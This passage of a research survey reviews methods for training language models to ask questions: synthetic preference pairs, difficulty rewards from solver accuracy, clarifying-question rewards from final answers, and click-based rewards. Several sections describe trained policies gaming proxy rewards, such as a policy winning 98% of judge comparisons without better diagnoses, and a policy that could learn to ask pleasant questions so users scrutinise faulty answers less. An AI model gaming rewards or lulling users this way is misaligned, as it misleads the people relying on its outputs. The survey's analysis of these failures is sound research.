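Later in 2024, *EULER*, by Bonino, Sanmartino and colleagues, avoided this giveaway by taking both sides of each pair from one model. The model wrote five tutor replies to a student, and GPT-4o scored them on four criteria, such as whether the reply revealed the answer. The best and worst replies became the pair. With 500 to 650 training examples per dataset, the trained models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1, but GPT-4o was again the scorer. In longer conversations, the team found that their model drifted off topic and kept asking questions after the student had reached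 the answer. GPT-4o rated one reply at a time, so its scores couldn't reveal these faults.

In some recent projects, the winning response can still be identified by which model wrote it. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which trains language tutors, takes its winning responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its losing ones from small Llama and Gemma models.

### Making a question better or worse in one respect

Li and colleagues wanted pairs of questions that differ in only one quality. Their method, ALFA, starts with 4,463 follow-up questions that people asked on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients describe their symptoms. A large Llama model wrote a better and a worse version of each question for each of six attributes, with instructions to keep everything else the same.

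The six attributes are qualities of a good medical question, such as clarity and avoiding leading wording. For each attribute, the original question and its two rewrites make three pairs, which gives 18 pairs per question and about 80,000 in all.

To check the pairs, the team had GPT-4o rank the three versions on the attribute the Llama model was meant to change. They discarded a pair if GPT-4o's ranking contradicted the intended order. This removed 13.9% of the pairs and left 69,141. The table shows the share that passed.

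| Attribute | Better rewrite vs worse rewrite | Better rewrite vs original | Original vs worse rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 85.8% | 73.4% | 70.3% |
| Focus | 92.0% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| Answerability | 99.6% | 98.3% | 69.4% |
| Medical accuracy | 99.3% | 98.3% | 70.9% |
| Diagnostic relevance | 99.2% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Avoiding leading wording | 99.8% | 86.9% | 94.5% |

Two rewrites in opposite directions are easy to tell apart, but each is closer to the original. GPT-4o ranked the deliberately unclear version above the original human question about 30% of the time. Clarity had the lowest pass rate overall.

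Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had the same difficulty with replies to students' mathematical mistakes. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each wrong solution, and GPT-4.1 wrote five worse versions, each with a different fault, producing 29,390 pairs in total. The team read some of the pairs and found that many of the "less clear" replies were harmless paraphrases, so they gave those pairs half the weight of the others in training.

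Language models may be bad at writing unclearly without changing anything else. People without special training can judge clarity, so it makes sense to spend a small budget for human labels there.

### Combining six attributes in one question writer

Li and colleagues tried three ways to get one policy from six sets of pairs, one for each attribute. The simplest, data mixing, puts all the pairs into one training set. Reward fusion trains a reward model for each attribute, averages the weights of the six models, and uses the averaged model in PPO. Policy fusion trains a policy for each attribute and averages their weights.

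They then tested the policies in simulated consultations on 302 cases. The policy asks questions, and another language model plays the patient, using the record of a real forum conversation. A third, fixed model uses the patient's replies to answer a four-option multiple-choice question about the case. They also had GPT-4o compare each policy's individual questions with the untrained model's to calculate the win rate.

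| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| SFT on the human questions | 58.2% | 85.1% |
| SFT on the human questions and the improved rewrites | 54.7% | 85.8% |
| DPO on the synthetic pairs, with policy fusion | 65.1% | 88.1% |

The 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors highlighted in the study's abstract compares the last row with the first. Imitating the human questions produced about four-fifths of that improvement, and the synthetic pairs added three percentage points, or nine cases out of 302.

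The pairs helped a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model more. It went from 73.5% before training to 79.0% with SFT on the human questions and 87.8% with DPO on the pairs. SFT on both the human questions and the improved rewrites reached 83.8%, so learning from the contrast between good and bad versions seems to have helped beyond seeing more good ones.

It's less certain that separating the attributes helped. When the team trained the larger model on rewrites that were just better or worse overall, its accuracy was 85.8%, against 88.1% with separate attributes. But the overall version had 12,939 training pairs and the other had more than five times as many, so the extra data could explain the difference. Leaving out one attribute at a time gave stronger evidence. Without the pairs about leading wording, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 81.8%, the largest drop for any attribute.

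Such small differences are limited evidence because some of the quiz's answers are disputed. OpenAI's o1 wrote the multiple-choice questions and their answers, and the majority choice of the medical annotators matched o1's answer on 88.6% of the questions.

### Why a 98% win rate did not improve diagnosis

The results for the smaller model show how far a judge's preferences can depart from usefulness.

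| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, data mixing | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| DPO, policy fusion | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| PPO, data mixing | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| PPO, reward fusion | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| PPO, policy fusion | 64.8% | 86.8% |

With reward fusion, the PPO policy won nearly every comparison but led to fewer correct diagnoses than the PPO policy that won 65%. The difference of seven cases could easily be chance. The lack of any visible gain in diagnosis, despite a win rate 33 points higher, is harder to dismiss.

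GPT-4o had helped to select the training pairs, so a policy trained on them would learn to write questions that GPT-4o rates highly. But this can't fully explain the reward-fusion policy's results, because the medical annotators also strongly favored it, with a win rate of 86.3%. In one case, a woman wrote that her husband woke up drenched in sweat. The annotators' favorite question asked whether the sweating felt like intense heat or mild warmth, and which parts of the body it affected. The question sounds thorough, but an annotator who sees only the question can't know whether the answers would change the diagnosis.

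The judge could still recognize a clear improvement. It gave questions from verified medical experts a win rate of 50.5% against model-written questions, compared with 35.9% for questions from other forum users. All the trained policies also had higher win rates and higher diagnostic accuracy than the untrained model. But the judge's preferences were a poor guide to which of the trained policies would help most. Hosking and Riedel's automatic rewards had the same weakness.

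Li and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. One is that the simulated patient can answer only from what the real patient wrote on the forum, in response to questions people asked there. If a policy asks a better question about something else, the simulated patient can't answer it. This explanation is plausible, and the team could test it by counting how often each policy's questions went unanswered.

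The other reason Li and colleagues give is that the diagnosis model gets only 86.75% of cases right even with the complete record, which they describe as an upper bound. But the same limit applies to every policy, so it doesn't explain why one did worse than another. Some policies exceeded it, which the researchers attribute to questions that guided the diagnosis model's reasoning. The best policy-fusion result, 88.1%, is four cases above the limit, so luck is a simpler explanation.

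They also conclude that keeping the attributes separate for longer improves diagnosis, since policy fusion beat data mixing for the smaller model. But for the larger model, DPO with data mixing scored 88.7%, slightly above policy fusion. A team therefore has little reason to train six separate policies before trying one mixed dataset.

### Labels from the mistakes of answering models

When difficulty is the goal, the comparisons can come from how many models answer each question wrong, so no model has to judge the questions. Thorne, Robinson and colleagues wanted hard reading-comprehension questions for testing the search systems of museums and archives (*Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They had three question-answering models attempt about 8,000 existing SQuAD questions and scored each question from 0 to 3 by the number of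 models that got it wrong. Whenever two questions about the same passage had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred question.

A reward model trained on about 8,400 of these pairs picked the harder question in 70.7% of test pairs. Without the passage, its accuracy was 63.7%, so some of what it learned came from the questions' wording alone.

The team then trained a Llama 2 policy with PPO to write a question and its answer. Early runs were often unstable or produced a lot of malformed output, such as a question without an answer, or an answer that appeared more than once in the passage. They fixed this by changing the reward R for any malformed output to:

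−|R|

A malformed question that would have earned 2 gets −2 instead, and one that would have earned −2 still gets −2. The policy therefore can't gain a positive reward by breaking the format. Thorne and colleagues preferred this to a fixed penalty because the size of the penalty follows the reward model's own scores. They say a fixed penalty causes instability.

However, this rule can score a malformed question above a well-formed one. A malformed question with an original score of 0.1 gets −0.1, which is still better than the −2 that a well-formed but easy question might get. Training on pairs also doesn't fix where a reward model's zero falls, so the size of the penalty is partly arbitrary. *CoDiQ* (2026), a later system for generating difficult questions, ranks every valid question above every invalid one by giving valid questions a reward of at least 0.3 and invalid ones 0.

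PPO made the questions harder for all three answering models.

| Answering model | Accuracy on SFT questions | Accuracy on PPO questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| RetroReader | 61.6% | 58.2% |

These figures cover only questions that passed the format rules and that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated answerable. The share of questions that passed rose from 49% to 54%, so the policy didn't make questions harder just by producing more rejects. But the same three models supplied the labels and measured the difficulty, so the policy may have learned what is hard for those models. Nobody tested whether people found the questions harder.

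To check whether the questions worked, two human annotators read each of 50 passages with a generated question and either marked the answer or said there wasn't one. Two more settled any disagreements. They confirmed both question and answer in 52% of cases for both the SFT and PPO policies. So the extra difficulty came without an obvious loss of quality, although nearly half of each policy's output was unusable. With 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test could have missed a substantial decline.

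Rewarding difficulty is risky because an answering model may well fail on a flawed question, and the failure then counts as evidence of difficulty. The team's error analysis found that some questions reversed a relationship in the text, such as "What did the Ming dynasty represent?" for a passage about an explorer who represented the Ming dynasty. Others added facts. When a passage mentioned an unnamed museum, the policies asked about the Tate or the British Museum, and GPT-4o and Gemini consistently judged these questions answerable. The SFT and PPO policies also asked mostly about the beginning of a passage, as did SQuAD's human question writers.

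### Setting difficulty to a chosen level

A year later, Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, aimed for a requested difficulty instead of the highest possible. They replaced the three strong answering models with 77 of varying ability, which they made by training ten models on different amounts of data. They then estimated the difficulty of about 88,000 exam questions written by English teachers, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

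P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the answering model and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with an answering model and a question in place of two questions. The difficulty estimate uses more information than a count of failures because it accounts for each answering model's ability.

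For each passage and requested difficulty, the preferred question in the DPO data was a teacher's question of exactly that difficulty. The rejected one was another teacher's question about the same passage, picked at random. Because teachers wrote both, the policy couldn't use the author's style to tell them apart.

On a scale from −3 to 3, the average gap between requested and measured difficulty fell from 1.41 after SFT to 1.07 after DPO. When the requested difficulty was 2, the SFT policy's questions averaged 1.25 and the DPO policy's averaged 2.18. GPT-4.1 mini, given only examples in its prompt, produced easy questions at every requested level, so the training taught something that prompting didn't.

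However, the same 77 answering models were again used both to produce the labels and to test the results. GPT-4.1 mini judged 76% of the DPO policy's questions answerable, compared with 91% of the teachers'. Most answering models will get a question wrong if it has no correct option, so faulty questions may have inflated the measured difficulty. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own results, where invented details could make questions seem harder.

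Replacing the answering models with language models prompted to play students might not make the labels more realistic. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that much smaller models trained on student conversations were better than prompted language models at predicting what real students would say, even when the prompt contained a "cheat sheet".

### What the labels inherit from their makers

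Random mistakes are less of a problem in synthetic data than in human labels, because producing more pairs takes only computing time. If 13.9% of labels were wrong at random, the earlier rule for noisy labels implies that a reward model would need about 1.9 times as many, which would be expensive to collect from doctors. A small synthetic dataset doesn't have this advantage. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) tuned a tutor on one but switched to prompting GPT-4o after disappointing results, which it attributed to the small number of examples.

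Extra pairs don't help with mistakes that the labelling model makes every time. If GPT-4o labels a question full of medical jargon as clear, 10,000 more pairs will reinforce the same error in the reward model. Checking with a second model helps only where the two models' mistakes differ, and the questions about the Tate got past two checkers from different companies.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for mathematics tutoring on labels made by a model, and they acknowledge that it may have inherited the labelling model's biases. The reward model scored whole conversations on qualities such as guidance and emotional support. Reinforcement learning raised the tutor's average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but conversations grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Adding a length penalty brought conversations back to 6.9 rounds.

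Teachers still preferred the finished tutor in blind comparisons, choosing it 64% of the time and the model it started from 31% of the time. So labels from a model can produce gains that people notice, if the developers catch what the labels leave out.

### How people checked the labels and judges

Most of these teams used a small human sample somewhere, but they checked different things.

| Study | What people judged | Sample | Result |
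|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Follow-up questions from several policies | 100 cases | Win rates correlated 0.99 with GPT-4o's |
| Thorne and colleagues | Whether questions had a valid answer | 50 passages | 52% valid before and after PPO |
| Bonino and colleagues | Quality of tutor replies | 100 replies | Scores correlated 0.78 with GPT-4o's |
| Chang and colleagues | Which of two tutoring conversations was better | 300 pairs | Reward model agreed on 82% |
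| *DeepTutor* (2026) | Which of two tutoring systems was better | 45 sessions | Win rates on ten criteria correlated 0.82 with the judge's |

A reward model learns from individual pairs, so a judge's agreement with people on pairs is a more useful figure than the highest correlation in the table. Li and colleagues compared the average win rates of a handful of policies, and *DeepTutor* compared averages for ten criteria. Averages can match closely even when a judge and a person often disagree about individual questions, because the disagreements cancel out.

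Chang and colleagues, who report that figure, also found that their reward model agreed with teachers on 94% of pairs where one conversation was clearly better but on only 69% of close ones. GPT-5.1, with no special training, agreed with teachers on 78% of all pairs, 11 fewer out of 300 than the trained reward model. Two other reward models built for education were close to chance, at 51% and 46%, so a team can't assume that an existing reward model will agree with its own experts.

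None of the checks in the table tested the training pairs. Li and colleagues say that people should verify the rewrites in future work. Petukhova and colleagues did read some of their pairs, which is how they found the problem with clarity.

Such a check is affordable even with long contexts. Suppose a team makes synthetic pairs of reviewers' questions on six attributes, and shows an expert one pair per attribute for each of 50 papers without revealing which question is supposed to be better. At the earlier rates of 20 minutes to read a paper and 2 minutes per question, this takes about 37 hours and costs $3,700, less than a third of the price of 1,000 human training labels. Fifty pairs per attribute are enough to distinguish 95% label accuracy from 70%. The team can then keep the synthetic pairs for the attributes that pass and use its remaining expert hours on the others.

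## Can a question be judged by what happens after it is asked?

A question can sometimes be judged by what happens after it is asked. If a chatbot asks what someone means and then gives the right answer, the question was probably useful, regardless of what an annotator would have thought of its wording. Researchers have built labels from final answers, from the share of models that can solve a question, and from people's replies and clicks. These labels can be much cheaper than expert judgements, but each covers only part of what makes a question good.

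### Why the next message is too early to judge

Annotators who compare chatbot responses usually see a conversation and choose between two possible next messages. Suppose someone asks "Who is the highest paid football player?" One message names a soccer player and his salary, and the other asks whether the user means soccer or American football. An annotator who follows soccer will probably prefer the first, because it looks complete. The clarifying question helps only after the user replies, and the annotator never sees the reply.

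In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chatbots so often guess. When they tried the football question in May 2024, neither GPT-4 nor Google's Gemini asked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback.

They propose that annotators judge a response only after seeing where it leads.

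1. The model offers several responses to a query. Some are direct answers and others are clarifying questions.
2. Each annotator replies to every clarifying question according to what they took the query to mean.
3. The model uses the reply to give a final answer.
4. The annotator prefers the responses that led to the answer they expected.
5. Software ranks the responses by the share of annotators they satisfied. If a direct answer ties with a clarifying question, the direct answer wins.

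Suppose that two annotators have soccer in mind and one has American football.

| First response | Soccer annotators | American football annotator | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| Joe Burrow | Wrong | Right | 1/3 |
| Do you mean soccer or American football? | Right after replying | Right after replying | 3/3 |
| Do you mean this season or last season? | Right, because the model still guesses soccer | Wrong | 2/3 |

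The question about the sport wins. The question about the season ties with the direct answer, Ronaldo, so the tie rule ranks the direct answer higher. The rule also discourages questions about queries with only one meaning, where everyone gets the right answer either way and a question wastes their time.

The ranking depends on the model as well as the question. If the model can't answer questions about American football salaries, asking about the sport satisfies only the two soccer annotators, and the direct answer wins the tie. This trains the policy to ask only when it can use the reply, but a label can go out of date when the model that gives the final answer improves.

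### Testing the idea with simulated users

Zhang and colleagues designed the scheme for people but tested it only with simulated users. They started with real Google searches for which human annotators had found one or more acceptable answers. For each answer, a language model played a user who wanted that answer and replied to the clarifying questions. In the final tests, this model was GPT-4, which could decline to reply if a question didn't address the ambiguity. Declining counted as a failure. The team also threw out any reply that contained the expected answer.

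They used the resulting preferences to train three small models with DPO. The table shows each model's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, with labels from a reward model that sees only the next message | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
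| DPO, with labels from the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from the final answers beat labels from the next message by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the study summarizes as 4% to 5%. The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary annotation because the next-message labels came from Starling, a general chatbot reward model, rather than from people instructed on how to judge a clarifying question.

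The improvement on queries with only one accepted answer is suspicious. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these queries when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a question first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help even when a query is unambiguous. But the simulated user knew the answer and may have hinted at it without stating it. A real user searching for a singer's name usually can't give such hints.

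The team also trained models to choose between asking and answering. They measured how often a model correctly chose to answer directly, which is the right choice when the query has one meaning and the model's direct answer is correct. The reported gain was 3%, close to the average of the three differences here.

| Model | Trained on final answers | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 61.9% | 60.1% (a prompt that tells the model to check for ambiguity first) |
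| Llama 3 | 59.2% | 55.6% (random choice) |
| Gemma | 64.1% | 60.0% (random choice) |

For two of the three models, the best alternative was to decide at random when to ask, so the training taught them only a little about when to do so. Llama 2's decisions matched people's labels of which queries were ambiguous only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random decisions and 59% for a separate classifier. Some of that mismatch is intentional, since the scheme discourages a model from asking when it couldn't use the reply.

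Using real annotators would be time-consuming. The team generated six clarifying questions for each query, so five annotators would have to write 30 replies and read 30 final answers in total. At half a minute per exchange, one query would take 15 minutes of annotator time. Annotators would also need a working model to talk to, so they couldn't just label a file of saved questions.

### When there is no single right answer

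A request for a pasta recipe, unlike a factual query, has no correct answer to check against. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used simulated conversations to reward questions that reveal what a user wants. GPT-4 read a description of an invented person, such as a bistro owner who likes art and music, and wrote an ideal response to that person's request. A second model played the person. The policy being trained didn't see the description, so it had to ask the person questions.

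The policy generated ten short conversations for each combination of person and request. The team kept the one that made the ideal response most probable under the original model. If the person is vegetarian and the ideal response is a vegetarian recipe, asking about diet should raise that probability more than asking about cookware. The team then trained the policy on the selected conversations.

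The dataset had 25,500 combinations of person and request, made from only 110 people and 550 requests. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the policy's final responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The policy could have learned to keep asking questions and never do the task. The team prevented this by adding a final response from the previous version of the policy to each training conversation.

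*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) also used the conversation that made the ideal response least probable. After SFT on the best conversations, Dou and Liu used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. Their policy's responses beat the original model's in 83.15% of comparisons, compared with 73.83% for *STaR-GATE*'s method. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too. The new policy's win rate was 76% with the two responses in one order and 90% in the other, so they averaged the two.

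Later in training, the questions kept improving by the probability measure, but the final responses did not improve consistently. A conversation's outcome therefore depends on more than the quality of its questions. For example, a model can ask about diet, learn that the user is vegetarian and still suggest a bad recipe.

The probability of an ideal response also seems to be a weaker signal than a checked answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar reward on their factual queries, and it scored 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than checking the final answer. Checking the answer therefore seems better when there is one. When there isn't, these methods depend on GPT-4's prediction of what an invented person would want, and on a simulated person who never gets tired of questions.

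### Why solver accuracy measures difficulty

Researchers can test exam questions and training problems by having other models try to answer them. Thorne and colleagues labeled a question as harder when more models failed to answer it, but a question that every model fails may be broken rather than hard. More recent systems reward questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.

*CasePlay* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes multiple-choice questions from medical case reports and another, the solver, answers them without seeing the reports. The solver tries each question several times, and the writer's reward for difficulty is:

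reward = 1 − 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|

If the solver is right on six of eight attempts, its accuracy is 0.75 and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. Two correct attempts also give 0.5, four give the full reward of 1, and zero or eight give 0.

A bad question can earn the full reward. Suppose a question has two equally defensible options but the answer key accepts only one. A solver that recognizes both and picks one at random will be right half the time, which earns the full reward of 1. A question can also be moderately difficult because it asks for an obscure fact that no doctor needs.

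*CasePlay* found that many questions of medium difficulty were poor. It scored the quality of questions from an earlier system, using only those the solver answered correctly exactly half the time, and 31.3% scored 0.6 or lower. Training the solver on a random selection of them raised its average accuracy on medical and science tests from 63.1% to 63.5%. Training it on only those that scored above 0.6 raised its accuracy to 64.3%.

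They therefore added three quality scores to the reward, for whether a question combines several clues, requires several steps of reasoning and has plausible wrong options. The full system reached 66.2%, compared with 64.3% without the quality scores. They also assigned the writer a different fact in the report for each question, because otherwise 64.5% of its questions were about the diagnosis.

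*CasePlay* supplements the measured difficulty with quality scores assigned by the solver. These scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, but agreement between two models doesn't show that doctors would agree with either.

*Ask-E* rewards mathematics questions that exactly one of two solvers gets right. With only one solver, the question writer could succeed by writing something trivially easy or impossibly hard. With two solvers of different ability, the question must be hard enough that one fails and easy enough that the other succeeds. A third model supplies the answer key, and the benchmark rejects a question unless that model gives the same answer three times. The best question writer tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote questions in this range of difficulty 44.9% of the time.

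The three repeated answers protect against ambiguous questions. If a question has two defensible answers and every model picks one at random, exactly one solver will match the key half the time. The third model's three answers will all agree only a quarter of the time, so the benchmark would reject most such questions. Training used only one answer from the third model, so it lacked this protection. Training also gave a bonus for variety, to stop the policy from reusing one successful kind of question.

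Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, measured the difficulty of programming problems without an answer key. GPT-4o wrote eight solutions to each problem, and software ran them on a set of test inputs. The difficulty is:

difficulty = 1 − average share of solutions that give the most common output

Suppose a problem has two test inputs, and all eight solutions agree on the first but only four on the second. The average share in agreement is 0.75, so the difficulty is 0.25. For each prompt, the team generated eight problems and trained the question writer on the one with the highest difficulty.

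Solutions can also disagree because the problem is vague. The team removed problems for which over half the outputs were missing because the code had failed to run. This filter catches some broken problems, but it misses those that are clear enough to program yet can be read in two ways.

The team also checked whether difficult problems were useful for training. They trained another model on solutions to 3,000 of the most difficult problems from a pool of 50,000. It scored 39.3% on a programming benchmark, compared with 36.3% after training on a random 3,000 and 32.4% after training on the easiest. These benchmark results are better evidence of a problem's value than the difficulty score, because they measure whether a model learned something, but they don't show which problems in a set helped.

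Even the difficulty score was too slow to use as a reward in reinforcement learning. With eight problems per prompt, eight solutions per problem and 20 test inputs per solution, each prompt needs 1,280 program runs. The researchers suggest training a reward model to predict difficulty instead. This model would learn from measured outcomes without annotators, but, like the score, it would not distinguish hard problems from vague ones.

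### Learning which questions people answer

Real people ignore many questions, unlike simulated users and solvers, which answer whatever they receive. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used this as a training signal. Its software posted questions under photos on Instagram, such as "What type of dessert is that in the picture?" One person replied that it was coconut cake and tasted amazing. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, many of the people asked had taken the photos themselves, so they were likely to know the answer.

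The aim was to teach a vision model to recognize new things. The reward for each question had two parts:

reward = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The interaction reward came from how people had responded to earlier questions. The knowledge reward was higher when the vision model was less certain of the answer. A number α, between 0 and 1, set the balance between the two rewards. Suppose α is 0.5. A question about an unfamiliar machine part might score 0.9 for knowledge but 0.1 for interaction, because few people would answer it, giving a total of 0.5. A question about a dessert might score 0.6 on both, giving a total of 0.6.

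Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, the vision model's recognition of new visual information improved by 112%. The model did 25.6% better than a version that chose questions only for what it could learn from the answers. People had little interest in answering that version's questions. Choosing questions only to get replies also failed, because the model soon stopped learning anything new.

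A reply shows that someone was willing to answer, but not that the answer was worth having. A policy rewarded only for replies could ask every dog owner for their dog's name. A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because the person may have found the question boring, been busy or never seen it.

Replies also depend on how the question is phrased. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) reports experiments with adding social strategies to the wording of questions. Questions phrased by a model that had learned from examples of these strategies got more informative replies than questions phrased by fixed rules. A reward model trained on reply rates could therefore learn to favor friendly introductions before it learns which questions are worth asking.

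### Training suggested questions on clicks

Many chatbots suggest follow-up questions, and each click on one can serve as a preference label without hiring annotators. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) studies the AI assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. Researchers trained a model on click logs to predict how often users would click a suggestion, then used its predictions to train the policy, so the predictor was in effect a reward model. In a seven-day test with real users, the click rate rose by an average of 63%, 24% and 42% on three tasks, compared with the policy after SFT. These are relative increases, so a 63% gain could mean going from 10 clicks per 100 displays to about 16. Baidu didn't publish the actual rates.

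The predictor was trained on clicks on the original policy's suggestions, so it became less accurate when the policy improved a lot and its suggestions had much higher click rates. Reward models trained on hired annotators' labels are also less accurate on unfamiliar questions, but a company with millions of users can collect new labels quickly. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that updates its model every day from new interactions with Xiaobu, a phone assistant with over 150 million monthly users.

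Even at that scale, the data covers only the suggestions users saw, which Xiaobu had already filtered and ranked. If the filter always removes questions about rare topics, the policy never learns whether people would have wanted them. Showing a few randomly chosen suggestions would help, but some of them would be bad.

Clicks can also reward a question for being tempting. A user with an Ubuntu problem might click on "Why is everyone leaving Ubuntu?" instead of "How do I check my Ubuntu version?", even though the second would do more to solve the problem. The user clicks before seeing the answer, so the click can't show whether they were glad they asked.

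For this reason, companies usually measure other things too. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), another Baidu study, trained its click predictor on 14 days of logs and also measured the relevance and variety of the suggestions. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) studied the chatbot Cici. A language model and six human experts counted the useful suggestions in each group of up to three. The researchers also gave each version 5% of user traffic for seven days, and the best one raised the click rate by 34%.

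Click rates and usefulness scores rank all six versions, including the original, in the same order. This is good evidence that clicks can track usefulness, at least when the versions come from one team that is trying to make useful suggestions. But safety rose from 75.5% to 91.5% and then slipped to 90.5% in the version with the most clicks. The drop is small, but a team that looked only at clicks would have missed it.

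Human checks are also useful when a model has supplied part of the reward. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) used the same language model in training and on the panel of models that judged the results, so the paper relied mainly on clicks and human comparisons as independent evidence.

### How clarifying questions change the people who answer them

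Like clicks, people's satisfaction with the final answer can be a misleading measure, because answering a clarifying question can itself make them less critical. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation immediately.

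Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one task, a lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally, followed the user's answer, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Result | Without clarifying questions | With clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
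| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The recommendations that followed clarifying questions matched people's stated preferences, while the others were chosen at random. People who had answered questions also requested changes based on personal taste less often (for 11% of recommendations, compared with 19%). But they accepted more faulty recommendations too, although both groups saw the same number of them.

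People were most likely to miss an error when it was on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations and pointed out the error in 23%, compared with 43% and 37% when the error was on another topic. Both kinds of recommendation followed the preferences people had given, so being asked about a topic may have made people feel that it was settled. Zheng and colleagues note that the personalized text could also be the cause, and their experiment can't separate the two.

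The decisions were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. Still, the result matters for rewards based on satisfaction or acceptance. In this experiment, rewarding accepted recommendations would have favored asking questions by 13 percentage points even when every recommendation was faulty. A policy could learn to ask a pleasant question before each answer because doing so makes users less likely to complain.

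The same bias could affect Zhang and colleagues' scheme if real annotators used it. Their simulations avoided it because software compared each final answer with a known answer. With people, it would be safer if someone who hadn't taken part in the conversation checked the final answer against the user's original requirements.

### Which questions still need a judge

The consequence of asking a question can replace a human judgement of that question when it comes soon, clearly follows from the question, and is what the developer actually wants.

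| Kind of question | Consequence to measure | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question about a factual query | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the question was worth the user's time |
| Doctor's follow-up question | Whether the diagnosis is right, as in the test by Li and colleagues | Whether the question is clear and considerate |
| Exam question | How students of different ability answer it | Whether it tests something worth knowing |
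| Problem for training a model | Whether the model improves | Whether an individual problem is sound |
| Suggested question | Whether people click on it | Whether the answer was useful to them |
| Reviewer's question | Possibly a change to the paper, months later | Nearly everything |

Judging a question by what happens after it is asked works best for clarifying questions about facts, because the final answer arrives within a minute and software can often check it. Suggested questions are the cheapest to label, but only for companies that already have many users.

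A reviewer's question has no comparable test. The author may not respond for weeks, and a revised paper usually reflects several reviewers' comments. An author might add a sentence to satisfy a trivial question, or give a convincing reply to an excellent one and change nothing. Rewarding questions that lead to changes would therefore favor requests that are easy to grant.

A language model could still filter out some of the low-effort questions before an expert sees them. It could try to answer each question from the paper, and the team could discard any question that it answers by quoting a sentence. This wouldn't identify the good questions, because a question that the paper can't answer may be irrelevant to the research.
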